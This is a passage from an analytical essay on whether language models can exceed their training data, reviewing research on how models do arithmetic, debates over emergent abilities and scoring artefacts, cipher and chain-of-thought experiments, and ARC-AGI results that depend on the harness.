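Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched several language models for the neurons that matter most in answering short sums. They found a fairly small set, and most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One might respond when a number in the sum falls within a certain range, and another when the answer has a certain remainder after division. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron can find the answer, but the correct number usually fits more of the patterns than any other and so gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that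 the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly arrangement in three mid-sized language models. The models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, like the hand of a clock. On a circle with ten positions, 7 is seven tenths of the way round. Adding 8 turns the hand another eight tenths, past the top to 5, the last digit of 15. The models also use circles with 2, 5 and 100 positions. Together, the size and the circles form a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. When Kantamneni and Tegmark altered these representations, the models' answers changed in ways that fitted this account.

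The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels of detail. If a model stores numbers on a circle with ten positions, some of its neurons should respond to numbers ending in a particular digit.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The estimate can be rough. If it puts the answer between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because that is the only number in the range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which includes carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from the method it used.

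These methods are much less dependable than a calculator's circuit. The calculator's designers knew that their adder would work for every pair of digits, and that the result would be wrong only if it ran out of space. Nobody can give a similar guarantee for learned patterns, which may work well for sums common in text and badly for longer ones. A model can also write out a long sum digit by digit, as a person would on paper, but that is a different process from producing the answer in one go.

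This matters for the calculator argument because nobody designed these methods. The developers of language models know how to add, but they did not put that knowledge into the models, and researchers had to examine the models' internal workings to find out how they added.

### Is there a theory behind the scores?

Bender objects that claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite tests without a theory of how the system works. She finds it especially suspect when people who promote language models call the source of their capabilities mysterious, since she would expect engineers to understand what they have built. She suggests that testers who see "reasoning" in a model's output may only be reading it into a string of likely words.

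There is now a partial theory of how these abilities arise. Skills such as adding lower the loss, so training should produce them, and the studies of Othello-GPT and of arithmetic explain how particular models get their answers. These cases depend little on interpretation, because a move in Othello is either legal or not, and 2534 + 7261 is 9795 whoever reads the answer. A model can be adding or translating while it predicts likely words.

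It also seems too strict to require a theory before accepting any claim about what a system can do. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They had good evidence that it relieved pain, but no way to predict its effects in situations nobody had tested.

Bender has a good point about extrapolation, and research into models' internal workings supports it. A model that relies on a bag of heuristics can do very well on a test but fail on questions its heuristics don't cover. Researchers also understand only small parts of how models work. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's own researchers on "the massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts". Researchers have an account of how a model adds 36 and 59, but no comparable account of how one summarises a contract. For most skills, the evidence is still test scores, so claims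 about those skills should stay close to what the tests covered.

### Did language program the model?

Krakauer and colleagues raise a different objection. They point out that neural networks can approximate any function, and that many tasks, including arithmetic, are functions. They suggest that training on so much language may have implicitly "programmed" the models to carry out these tasks. Text might contain a more or less complete description of the world, reflect how people think, or act as a kind of programming language. They say there is no definitive evidence for any of these possibilities. But the more information language contains, the less surprising it is that a model trained on it has many abilities, and the less reason there is to call those abilities emergent.

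They compare this with physics, where many simple parts can produce complicated behaviour. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, though no designer or training process aimed at that property. A language model, in contrast, starts with complicated inputs, and training adjusts each of its parameters individually to fit them.

This is a reasonable objection to the word "emergent", and it is probably right about where the skills come from, but it does not help the calculator argument. Somebody at Busicom wrote the calculator's program knowing what it was for. If text has programmed a language model, its programmers were millions of people writing recipes, court judgments and homework answers for their own reasons, and the developers did not choose most of the resulting skills.

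### Skills that the data never reward

The same mechanism also implies limits. If a skill does not help a model predict any token in the training text, acquiring it does not reduce the loss, so pretraining does not favor it.

Rare skills have a similar problem. In the version of Michaud's theory that *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses, a model can learn a task only if the training text contains enough tokens that call for it:

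*D* ≥ *T* / *p*

The number of tokens in the training text, *D*, must be at least *T*/*p*, where *T* is the number of relevant tokens that the task requires and *p* is the share of tokens that are relevant. If a skill requires 1,000 examples and one token in 10 million provides one, the model needs at least 10 billion tokens of text. Repeating the same text does not remove this requirement, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), because repetition adds no new rare skills. These results come from a simplified theory, and the real thresholds are unlikely to be so exact.

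The objective also rewards predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was correct. If many web pages contain the same wrong sum, a model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake. Nolfi's claim that better skills always mean a lower prediction error is therefore too strong. Developers can correct some of these mistakes later with reinforcement learning, but then they have chosen to train the skill.

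It is less clear what happens when the training data reward two skills separately but rarely together. Liu and colleagues found mixed results on combined tasks. One seven-billion-parameter model learned to translate a French word into English and put it in capitals. But scores on tasks that involved reversing a word's letters usually stayed at zero throughout the period of training they studied.

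## Abilities that appear as models are scaled up

Larger models trained on more text usually reach a lower loss. If they do this partly by learning new skills, they should be able to do things that smaller models cannot. Researchers can check this by giving the same tests to models of different sizes, and much of the literature on "emergent abilities" reports such comparisons.

### Three claims under one name

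Researchers use the word "emergence" for several different findings. Krakauer and colleagues separate three claims about language models:

- a model's score on some task improves sharply as the model or its training data grow
- a model has an ability that nobody specifically trained it for
- a model forms an internal model of the world while learning to predict tokens.

Only the second claim directly contradicts the calculator argument. A chess engine that suddenly became much stronger when its developers doubled its size would still only play chess. Othello-GPT formed an internal representation of the board, but used it for the one game it was trained on. An ability that nobody trained for would count against the argument even if it had improved slowly over several generations of models.

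Sharp improvements have nevertheless received most of the attention, partly because they are easy to see on a graph and partly because they suggest that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

### The findings of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. They adapted the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Researchers have cited their paper more than 5,500 times, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences.

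Wei and colleagues mostly collected results that other groups had published. In a typical case, researchers gave models a few worked examples in a prompt, followed by a new question of the same kind, and plotted the scores against the amount of computation used in training. The scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose. In an example that Krakauer and colleagues take from a later survey, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

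The table gives some of the sizes at which Wei and colleagues found that an ability had appeared.

| Task | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Questions that invite common false answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
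| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size at which an ability appears can differ from one family of models to another. GPT-3 began to pass one test of arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that better training data could lower the threshold, and they do not claim that any ability requires a particular size.

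"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also reports that some techniques help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got the same benefit from instruction fine-tuning in smaller models with a different design.

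Wei and colleagues write that these tasks "are not explicitly included in pre-training". That is true in the sense that nobody set out to teach GPT-3 to add. But web pages contain many sums, so these results, like those from translation, do not show that the models could do tasks that were absent from their training data.

### How the scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rise in the curves often comes from how researchers score the answers, while the models themselves improve steadily.

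Suppose an answer consists of five tokens and earns a mark only if all five are right. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each token right, and one mistake does not affect the next, then

share of answers fully correct ≈ *p*⁵

The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, but it gives curves of the right shape. The table compares this score with the average number of wrong tokens, which is 5 × (1 − *p*).

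| Chance of getting each token right | All five right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

A model that gets half the tokens right scores close to zero if an answer counts only when every token is correct. The score stays low through most of the model's improvement, then rises sharply once nearly every token is right.

The same calculation, run backwards, converts the scores for three-digit addition into the share of digits each model got right. If each answer is treated as three separate digits (a simplification, because some answers have four digits and a token can hold more than one), scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits correct. The middle model was only about twice the size of the smallest, but the largest was more than 13 times the size of the middle one, so the gains should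 be compared per doubling in size. The share of fully correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling over the first interval and 19 over the second. The share of correct digits rose by about 19 points per doubling and then 13, so it shows no jump like the one in fully correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. A small model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will probably get none right on a 100-question test, so it can appear to lack an ability that it has to a slight degree.

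"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. More than 92 per cent of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had listed as emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gives full marks if the model's most probable option is correct and none otherwise. The paper also reports jumps produced on purpose in networks that process images. One network reproduced pictures a little better with each increase in size, but it seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

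In their simulations, a small rise in the rate of wrong tokens also caused a steep fall in BLEU, the translation score. A large gap between two models' BLEU scores may therefore reflect a smaller gap in how many words they get right.

Schaeffer has sometimes stated the conclusion more strongly than the paper does. He told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

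Smoother scores have problems too, because a score can rise smoothly without measuring progress in arithmetic. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to add 10 and 11. Counting wrong digits treats the answers 22 and 11 as equally good, since each has one wrong digit, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

Larger models still gain the ability even if their performance improves smoothly rather than suddenly. Someone who needs three-digit sums can make some use of a model that gets 80 per cent of them right, but not of one that gets 1 per cent right, however researchers plot the results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that small models do slightly better than chance, so the ability was not completely absent. This undermines the word "emergent" in Wei's sense, but it does not support the calculator argument,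 according to which the ability should not be there at any size.

### Are they all one ability?

Krakauer and colleagues report another deflationary explanation, from Sheng Lu and colleagues' 2024 paper *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, as Gemini did with Kalamang. Lu and colleagues argue that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, that fine-tuning makes them better at following instructions, and that these two improvements together explain most of the abilities researchers had listed separately.

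If this is right, a list of more than a hundred emergent abilities mostly shows one general skill applied to many tests. That would make the list less impressive, but a calculator lacks this skill. It cannot work out an unfamiliar operation from three examples and apply it to a fourth case. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do this to some extent, although they were trained only to predict the next token. Lubana and colleagues count in-context learning itself as an emergent capability under their definition.

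The part about fine-tuning is more useful to a sceptic, because it means developers trained the model to follow instructions. The remaining question is how much a new instruction can differ from the fine-tuning examples before the model fails.

### Thresholds in the loss

Size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, can outperform the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU because its developers trained it on more and better-filtered text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares models by their loss.

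"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports tests of more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions. All the models were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained for a long time performed like a larger one trained briefly.

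On eight of the question sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, a set of mathematical word problems in English, and a Chinese translation of those problems. Du and colleagues suggest that these tasks are harder than the other eight.

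They also checked whether the flat stretch came from all-or-nothing scoring. On the two sets of exam questions, the probability the models gave the correct option also stayed flat up to the same threshold and then rose. Schaeffer and colleagues had made LaMDA's jumps disappear by using another measure, the Brier score. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the right value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

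Du and colleagues explain why an improving Brier score can mislead. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, averaging 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second model has no more information about the answer than the first, but its score is twice as good because it is not overconfident. In their tests, the Brier score improved before the threshold but was still no better than a guesser could achieve. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have been of this kind.

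They propose to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower loss. To connect this with size, they use an established formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters when the amount of training text is fixed:

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α

*N*₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If an ability appears when the loss falls to η, the model needs at least

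*N* = *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. This works only if η is greater than *L*∞. If it is lower, adding parameters will never produce the ability, and the developers would need more text as well.

This is good evidence that some thresholds do not depend on the choice of score. But it comes from a few question sets, two of which contain the same problems in different languages. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this mixture of text, because losses on different training data are not comparable.

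### Why a skill might arrive suddenly

Lubana and colleagues built a small, artificial case in which they could see what a model learns just before its scores jump. They also defined emergence more strictly. Performance on a task that needs the ability must improve sharply, performance on several tasks must improve together, and the improvement must coincide with the model learning some general structure in the data.

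Researchers invented a language with sentences such as "tall man slowly walked to small library". It described 900 things using 18,000 properties and ten classes, and each thing could have only the properties of its class. They trained a small model to write sentences in the language, unscramble sentences and write sentences containing given words.

The model began to produce grammatical sentences within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, going from almost no correct combinations to almost all. Its scores for unscrambling sentences and for using given words jumped shortly afterwards. Much later, it began to learn which descriptions fit which things. It reached 30 to 35 per cent on these, whereas Lubana and colleagues calculate that a model relying on memorised pairs could have reached at most 20 per cent. The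 model had therefore worked out some combinations that it had never seen.

They explain this last stage by analogy with percolation, the study in physics and mathematics of how scattered links join up into one large network. Suppose the training text mentions a man walking, a stoic man and a lawyer walking. These phrases form a chain from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic", so a model could infer that "stoic lawyer" is also acceptable. If the text only ever describes telephones as ringing, nothing connects "telephone" to "stoic".

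With only a few links, most chains are short. Past a certain density, a large share of the things and properties in a class become connected, and the number of possible inferences grows rapidly. For *E* things and *K* properties with random links, this happens when the text has supplied about

√(*E* × *K*)

different pairs. In this experiment each class had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs, or 0.25 per cent. The formula describes when the pairs join up, and a network may need many more examples before its answers change. But it does explain how steadily adding data could have a sudden effect, and Lubana and colleagues report that it predicts how the transition moves when they change the structure of the data.

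The model was trained to unscramble sentences, so someone who believes that AI systems can do only what they are trained to do could accept that it suddenly became good at this. The unseen combinations are harder to dismiss, although they came from the same ten classes and used words the model already knew.

### Can anyone forecast the next ability?

If an ability has a threshold, scores from models below the threshold give little warning of it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some warning. They fine-tuned weak models on examples of a task, and these models began to succeed at a higher loss, and so earlier in their development, than models that were only prompted. Fine-tuning on more examples made the threshold come earlier still.

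Their method starts with copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, all of which do about as badly on the task as a guesser when prompted. They fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data and fit the results to the formula

score = *A* × max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *L* is the loss of the copy before fine-tuning, *B* is the score for guessing and *A* is how steeply scores rise after the threshold. *E*(*D*) is the loss at which the rise begins when the fine-tuning set contains *D* examples. They assume that

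*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^γ + *C*

and estimate *k*, γ and *C* from the data. Finally, they reduce *D* to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt and read off the predicted threshold.

Snell and colleagues then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the real one. For MMLU and the English word problems, they could predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation, but the other two tests required models trained with about half. They contrast this with OpenAI's predictions, which used models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Those were for tasks on which the smaller models had already begun to improve, and further improvement is much easier to predict.

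They also applied the method to a hard programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost no problems. It predicted that models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that more pretraining would have produced anyway, or it might bring out an ability that the weak model already had. If the second explanation is correct, a low score for a prompted model would be poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

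Chance makes forecasting harder still. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. On addition problems longer than those in their training data, the models fell into two groups, one much better than the other. The groups also appeared on a continuous score, the error on the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain them. Models of the same size, trained the same way, can therefore end up with different abilities, and a forecaster may be able to give only the probability that a model will have a particular ability.

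Researchers are still studying whether the jumps are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, and that it remains an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. This seems fair, since Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed to explain every case and Du and colleagues found thresholds on only some tests.

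Forecasts like Snell's also require someone to choose a test first. They can estimate when a model will begin to solve a given kind of programming problem, but they cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people probably did not know the full range of tasks that language models could do from a prompt.

### When Krakauer and colleagues would use the word

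Krakauer and colleagues think that most of this literature misuses the word "emergence". In other sciences, they write, a property is emergent only if it allows a new and simpler description of the system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can use quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without following each molecule. By this definition, a property can be emergent without appearing suddenly or surprising anyone.

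They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description
- the system changes rapidly from one organisation to another, as water does when it freezes
- the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently
- it finds a small set of building blocks, a kind of alphabet, from which it can represent much else
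- it can use what it acquired from one task to do different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues contrast a quartz crystal with a language model as part of a wider distinction. They call emergence "knowledge-out" when it comes from simple parts, as in the crystal, and "knowledge-in" when a system takes its structure from a complicated environment, as animals, economies and language models do. Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence, but the researchers want evidence of it from inside the system.

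Krakauer and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on test scores. A computer program may fail completely until a programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly. Its score jumps, but nobody would call the ability emergent. A language model could likewise start passing a test because training had supplied one last piece. Krakauer and colleagues are more interested in a study that found a model forming a new internal representation of syntax as its loss fell sharply.

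A 2025 paper suggests checking several assumptions before claiming that an ability has emerged. The ability should be new and general, should not depend on memorised answers, should be absent from simpler models, and should be unexpected given the training data and the model's size. According to the paper, nobody had conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to call an ability emergent, but it is stricter than the dispute about calculators requires. If a model can add, it does not matter for that dispute whether smaller models can add too, or whether a well-informed person would have expected it. Memorisation does matter, but research into how models add suggests that they do more than recall stored answers.

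### The same function with different abilities

Comparing models of different sizes shows, as the translation experiments do not, that models with the same training objective can differ in what they are able to do. The three models in the addition example match the sizes of three versions of GPT-3. Wei and colleagues note that developers of model families, including GPT-3's, often train every size on the same number of examples. The versions had the same objective, and OpenAI had no separate arithmetic-related purpose for the large one. Yet one version could do most three-digit sums and another could do almost none.

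Defining a model's function by its purpose, its training objective or its training data therefore gives the same function to a model that can add and one that cannot. We can't use any of these definitions to determine which abilities a particular model has, because the two models differ only in their learned function.

The version of the calculator argument based on training data still holds, in a weaker form. The data may limit what a model can learn, while the model's size and training determine how much of that it does learn. Scaling widened GPT-3's range of abilities, as it would not for a spam filter, because GPT-3's training text contained many tasks that the smaller versions had not learned.

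Results from small models can also be a poor guide to what larger ones will do. GPT-3 could not do the Word in Context task, even with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the cause might be the network's design or its objective of predicting the next token, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same general design and objective, but only in its largest version, so the obstacle had been size rather than the design or objective.

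Scale will not necessarily overcome every failure. In 2022, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. Wei and colleagues called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but Du and colleagues warn that larger models are not guaranteed to reach new thresholds.

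## How far outputs can go beyond the training data

The version of the calculator argument that is hardest to refute is that a language model can only recombine what its training data contain. How serious this limit is depends on how much a recombination can differ from the data.

Bender discusses a third meaning of "generalization" besides success on held-out data and the reuse of one algorithm in many systems. She writes that some researchers are striving for a "general learning algorithm" that could learn as flexibly as people do. She considers this far more problematic than the other two, partly because researchers have accepted poor substitutes for it, such as the size of a dataset or the number of subtasks in a test.

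Neither end of this range settles the dispute. Even a spam filter succeeds on emails that its developers held back, and a model could have abilities outside its data without learning as flexibly as a person. It helps to separate three things that a model might produce:

- a new output, such as a French translation of a sentence that nobody has written before
- a new combination of skills, such as translating a sentence into French and then putting it into a cipher, when the data contain translations and ciphers but never both together
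- a new skill, meaning a kind of task that has no examples in the data and is more than a chain of familiar tasks.

The boundaries are blurry because almost any task looks like a combination when divided into small enough steps. But a model that produces new outputs may still fail at new combinations.

### Ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The reader decodes a message by moving every letter back the same number of places, and this method works for any shift and any message. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide puzzle hints from readers who don't want to see them.

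*Embers of Autoregression* reports 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, is about 60 times more common in internet text than a shift of 2, and both models decoded it much better. When the researchers used a shift of 12 to encode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

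The models also did better when the answer was a likely sentence. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of rot-13 messages containing sentences from news articles, but only 13 per cent when the researchers had replaced some of the words and shuffled most of them, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The researchers explain this effect with a rule from probability theory:

P(sentence | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | sentence) × P(sentence)

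The first term on the right measures how well a sentence fits the cipher text, and the second measures how common the sentence is. If a model decoded perfectly, every wrong sentence would score zero for fit, so how common it was would not matter. Suppose instead that a model gives the correct, odd sentence 0.9 for fit and a wrong, ordinary one 0.01, and that the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times more common. Multiplying the terms gives a ratio of 0.9 to 10, so the model rates the wrong sentence about eleven times higher. The researchers claim only that models' mistakes should follow this pattern, not that models actually carry out the calculation.

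GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave the wrong answer when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. A calculator handles both equally well because it did not learn from examples in which one formula was more common.

This is good evidence that the training data affect what a model does well, but it does not show that the model can only repeat those data. The researchers made the shuffled sentences themselves, so GPT-4 could hardly have memorised the answers, and 13 per cent is far more than anyone would get by guessing. So the model was producing new outputs, but unreliably. The researchers explicitly claim only that some tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. They also used plain prompts, knowing that others would get better results.

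McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early "reasoning model" from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* Developers train such models with reinforcement learning to write out steps before they answer. On rare versions of tasks, o1-preview did far better than earlier models. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the usual first letter. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely.

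When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, some of the gap between common and rare versions came back. If every word in a list began with *i*, the model was better at sorting it alphabetically than in reverse. The model also wrote many more tokens when decoding rare ciphers than when decoding common ones, even where its accuracy was about the same.

Models improved further in 2025, but unevenly. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used nonsense words, so that models could not guess the answer by choosing a likely sentence. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had failed to decode. In another test, DeepSeek-R1 encoded a message with the right intermediate steps but gave the wrong final answer. *CipherBank* (2025) found that no model excelled at every cipher in the test, and that the models had particular trouble with the Vigenère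 cipher, in which the shift changes from letter to letter.

These results show how training data can affect a model's mistakes, but the percentages are a poor guide to models released in 2026. A model that can run code can decode any shift cipher with a short program.

### Reasoning step by step outside the training data

Researchers rarely know exactly what was in an ordinary language model's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on an artificial task. The models applied two operations to a string of letters and wrote down both the intermediate result and the answer.

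One operation is rot-13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. There are four ordered pairs of operations: rot-13 twice, the move twice, and one of each in either order.

The models got every answer right when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, but only 0.01 per cent right when it used a pair missing from that data, even if they had practised both operations in other pairs. In one version, the models had never seen rot-13 applied twice. They could turn APPLE into NCCYR but not back into APPLE. Instead, they tended to follow the most similar pair they had practised, which would move the first letter to the end and give CCYRN.

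Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. Sometimes they added or dropped letters, which brought the total back to four. Inserting a meaningless token into the question reduced accuracy too.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning works on problems close to the training data and is a "brittle mirage" beyond them. They support this with a mathematical bound. Leaving out a term that becomes small when there are many training examples, it is

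error on the test ≤ error in training + 2*B*Δ

Here *B* is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how much the training and test examples differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The formula gives only an upper limit on the error. Once Δ reaches 0.5, that limit is at least *B*, which no error can exceed anyway. For a very different task, the formula is therefore consistent with any result, including a perfect score, so the case for a mirage depends on the experiments.

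Some of the failures were also inevitable. In two of the test conditions, the training data contained only one of the operations, and the models scored zero when the test required the other, as would a person who had never been told what that operation did. The result for missing pairs is much more interesting, because anyone who understood both operations separately could apply one of them twice.

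The blogger Sean Goedecke, replying to an early version of the paper, objected that its main model had only about 600,000 parameters. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, he also argues that the task is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or detect its own errors. He adds that people rely on templates too and do badly outside their own fields, and that the paper never compares the models with people.

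Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about size in the current version of their paper. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the artificial task. All showed similar patterns. Goedecke's point about people is weaker here, since most people who had learned both operations could probably manage the missing pair.

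The training data may explain the failure better than the models' size does. With only three pairs to learn, a model can reach a perfect score by treating each pair as one fixed procedure, so training does little to make it learn the operations separately. Ordinary text combines skills in many more ways, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested had learned some, but not all, combined tasks from it. In Zhao's experiments, fine-tuning quickly repaired the failure even though only about 0.015 per cent of the data showed the missing operations.

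Other researchers have questioned whether the steps a model writes down produce its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several of their experiments. In one, a model did just as well on a formal reasoning task when researchers replaced its correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones. In another, strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. In a third, between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in some openly available models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

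These results are a reason not to treat a model's written steps as a record of how it got its answer, but they do not show that the answer is wrong or that the model had seen it before. It is also unclear how far the older failures apply to current systems. A 2025 paper from Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles above a certain complexity. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models caused the collapse, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to test.

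### ARC-AGI and games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, are designed to measure whether a system can pick up a skill it has not practised. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers doesn't help much.

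A good score on these puzzles does not prove broad ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 contest, reports that networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining achieved competitive results. Such a network cannot hold a conversation or translate a sentence. Many other entries used a "refinement loop", in which, for each puzzle, a system repeatedly proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. Quanta also describes a Santa Fe Institute study in which reasoning models solved similar visual puzzles by "surface-level 'shortcuts'", without finding the intended rule.

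ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nothing explains the rules, the goal or which squares belong to the same object, so the player has to experiment. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number that people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

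When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the company's next model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference between those two scores comes from the harness, the program that passes information between the game and the model.

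With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so they still fit. The table shows some of Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
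|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
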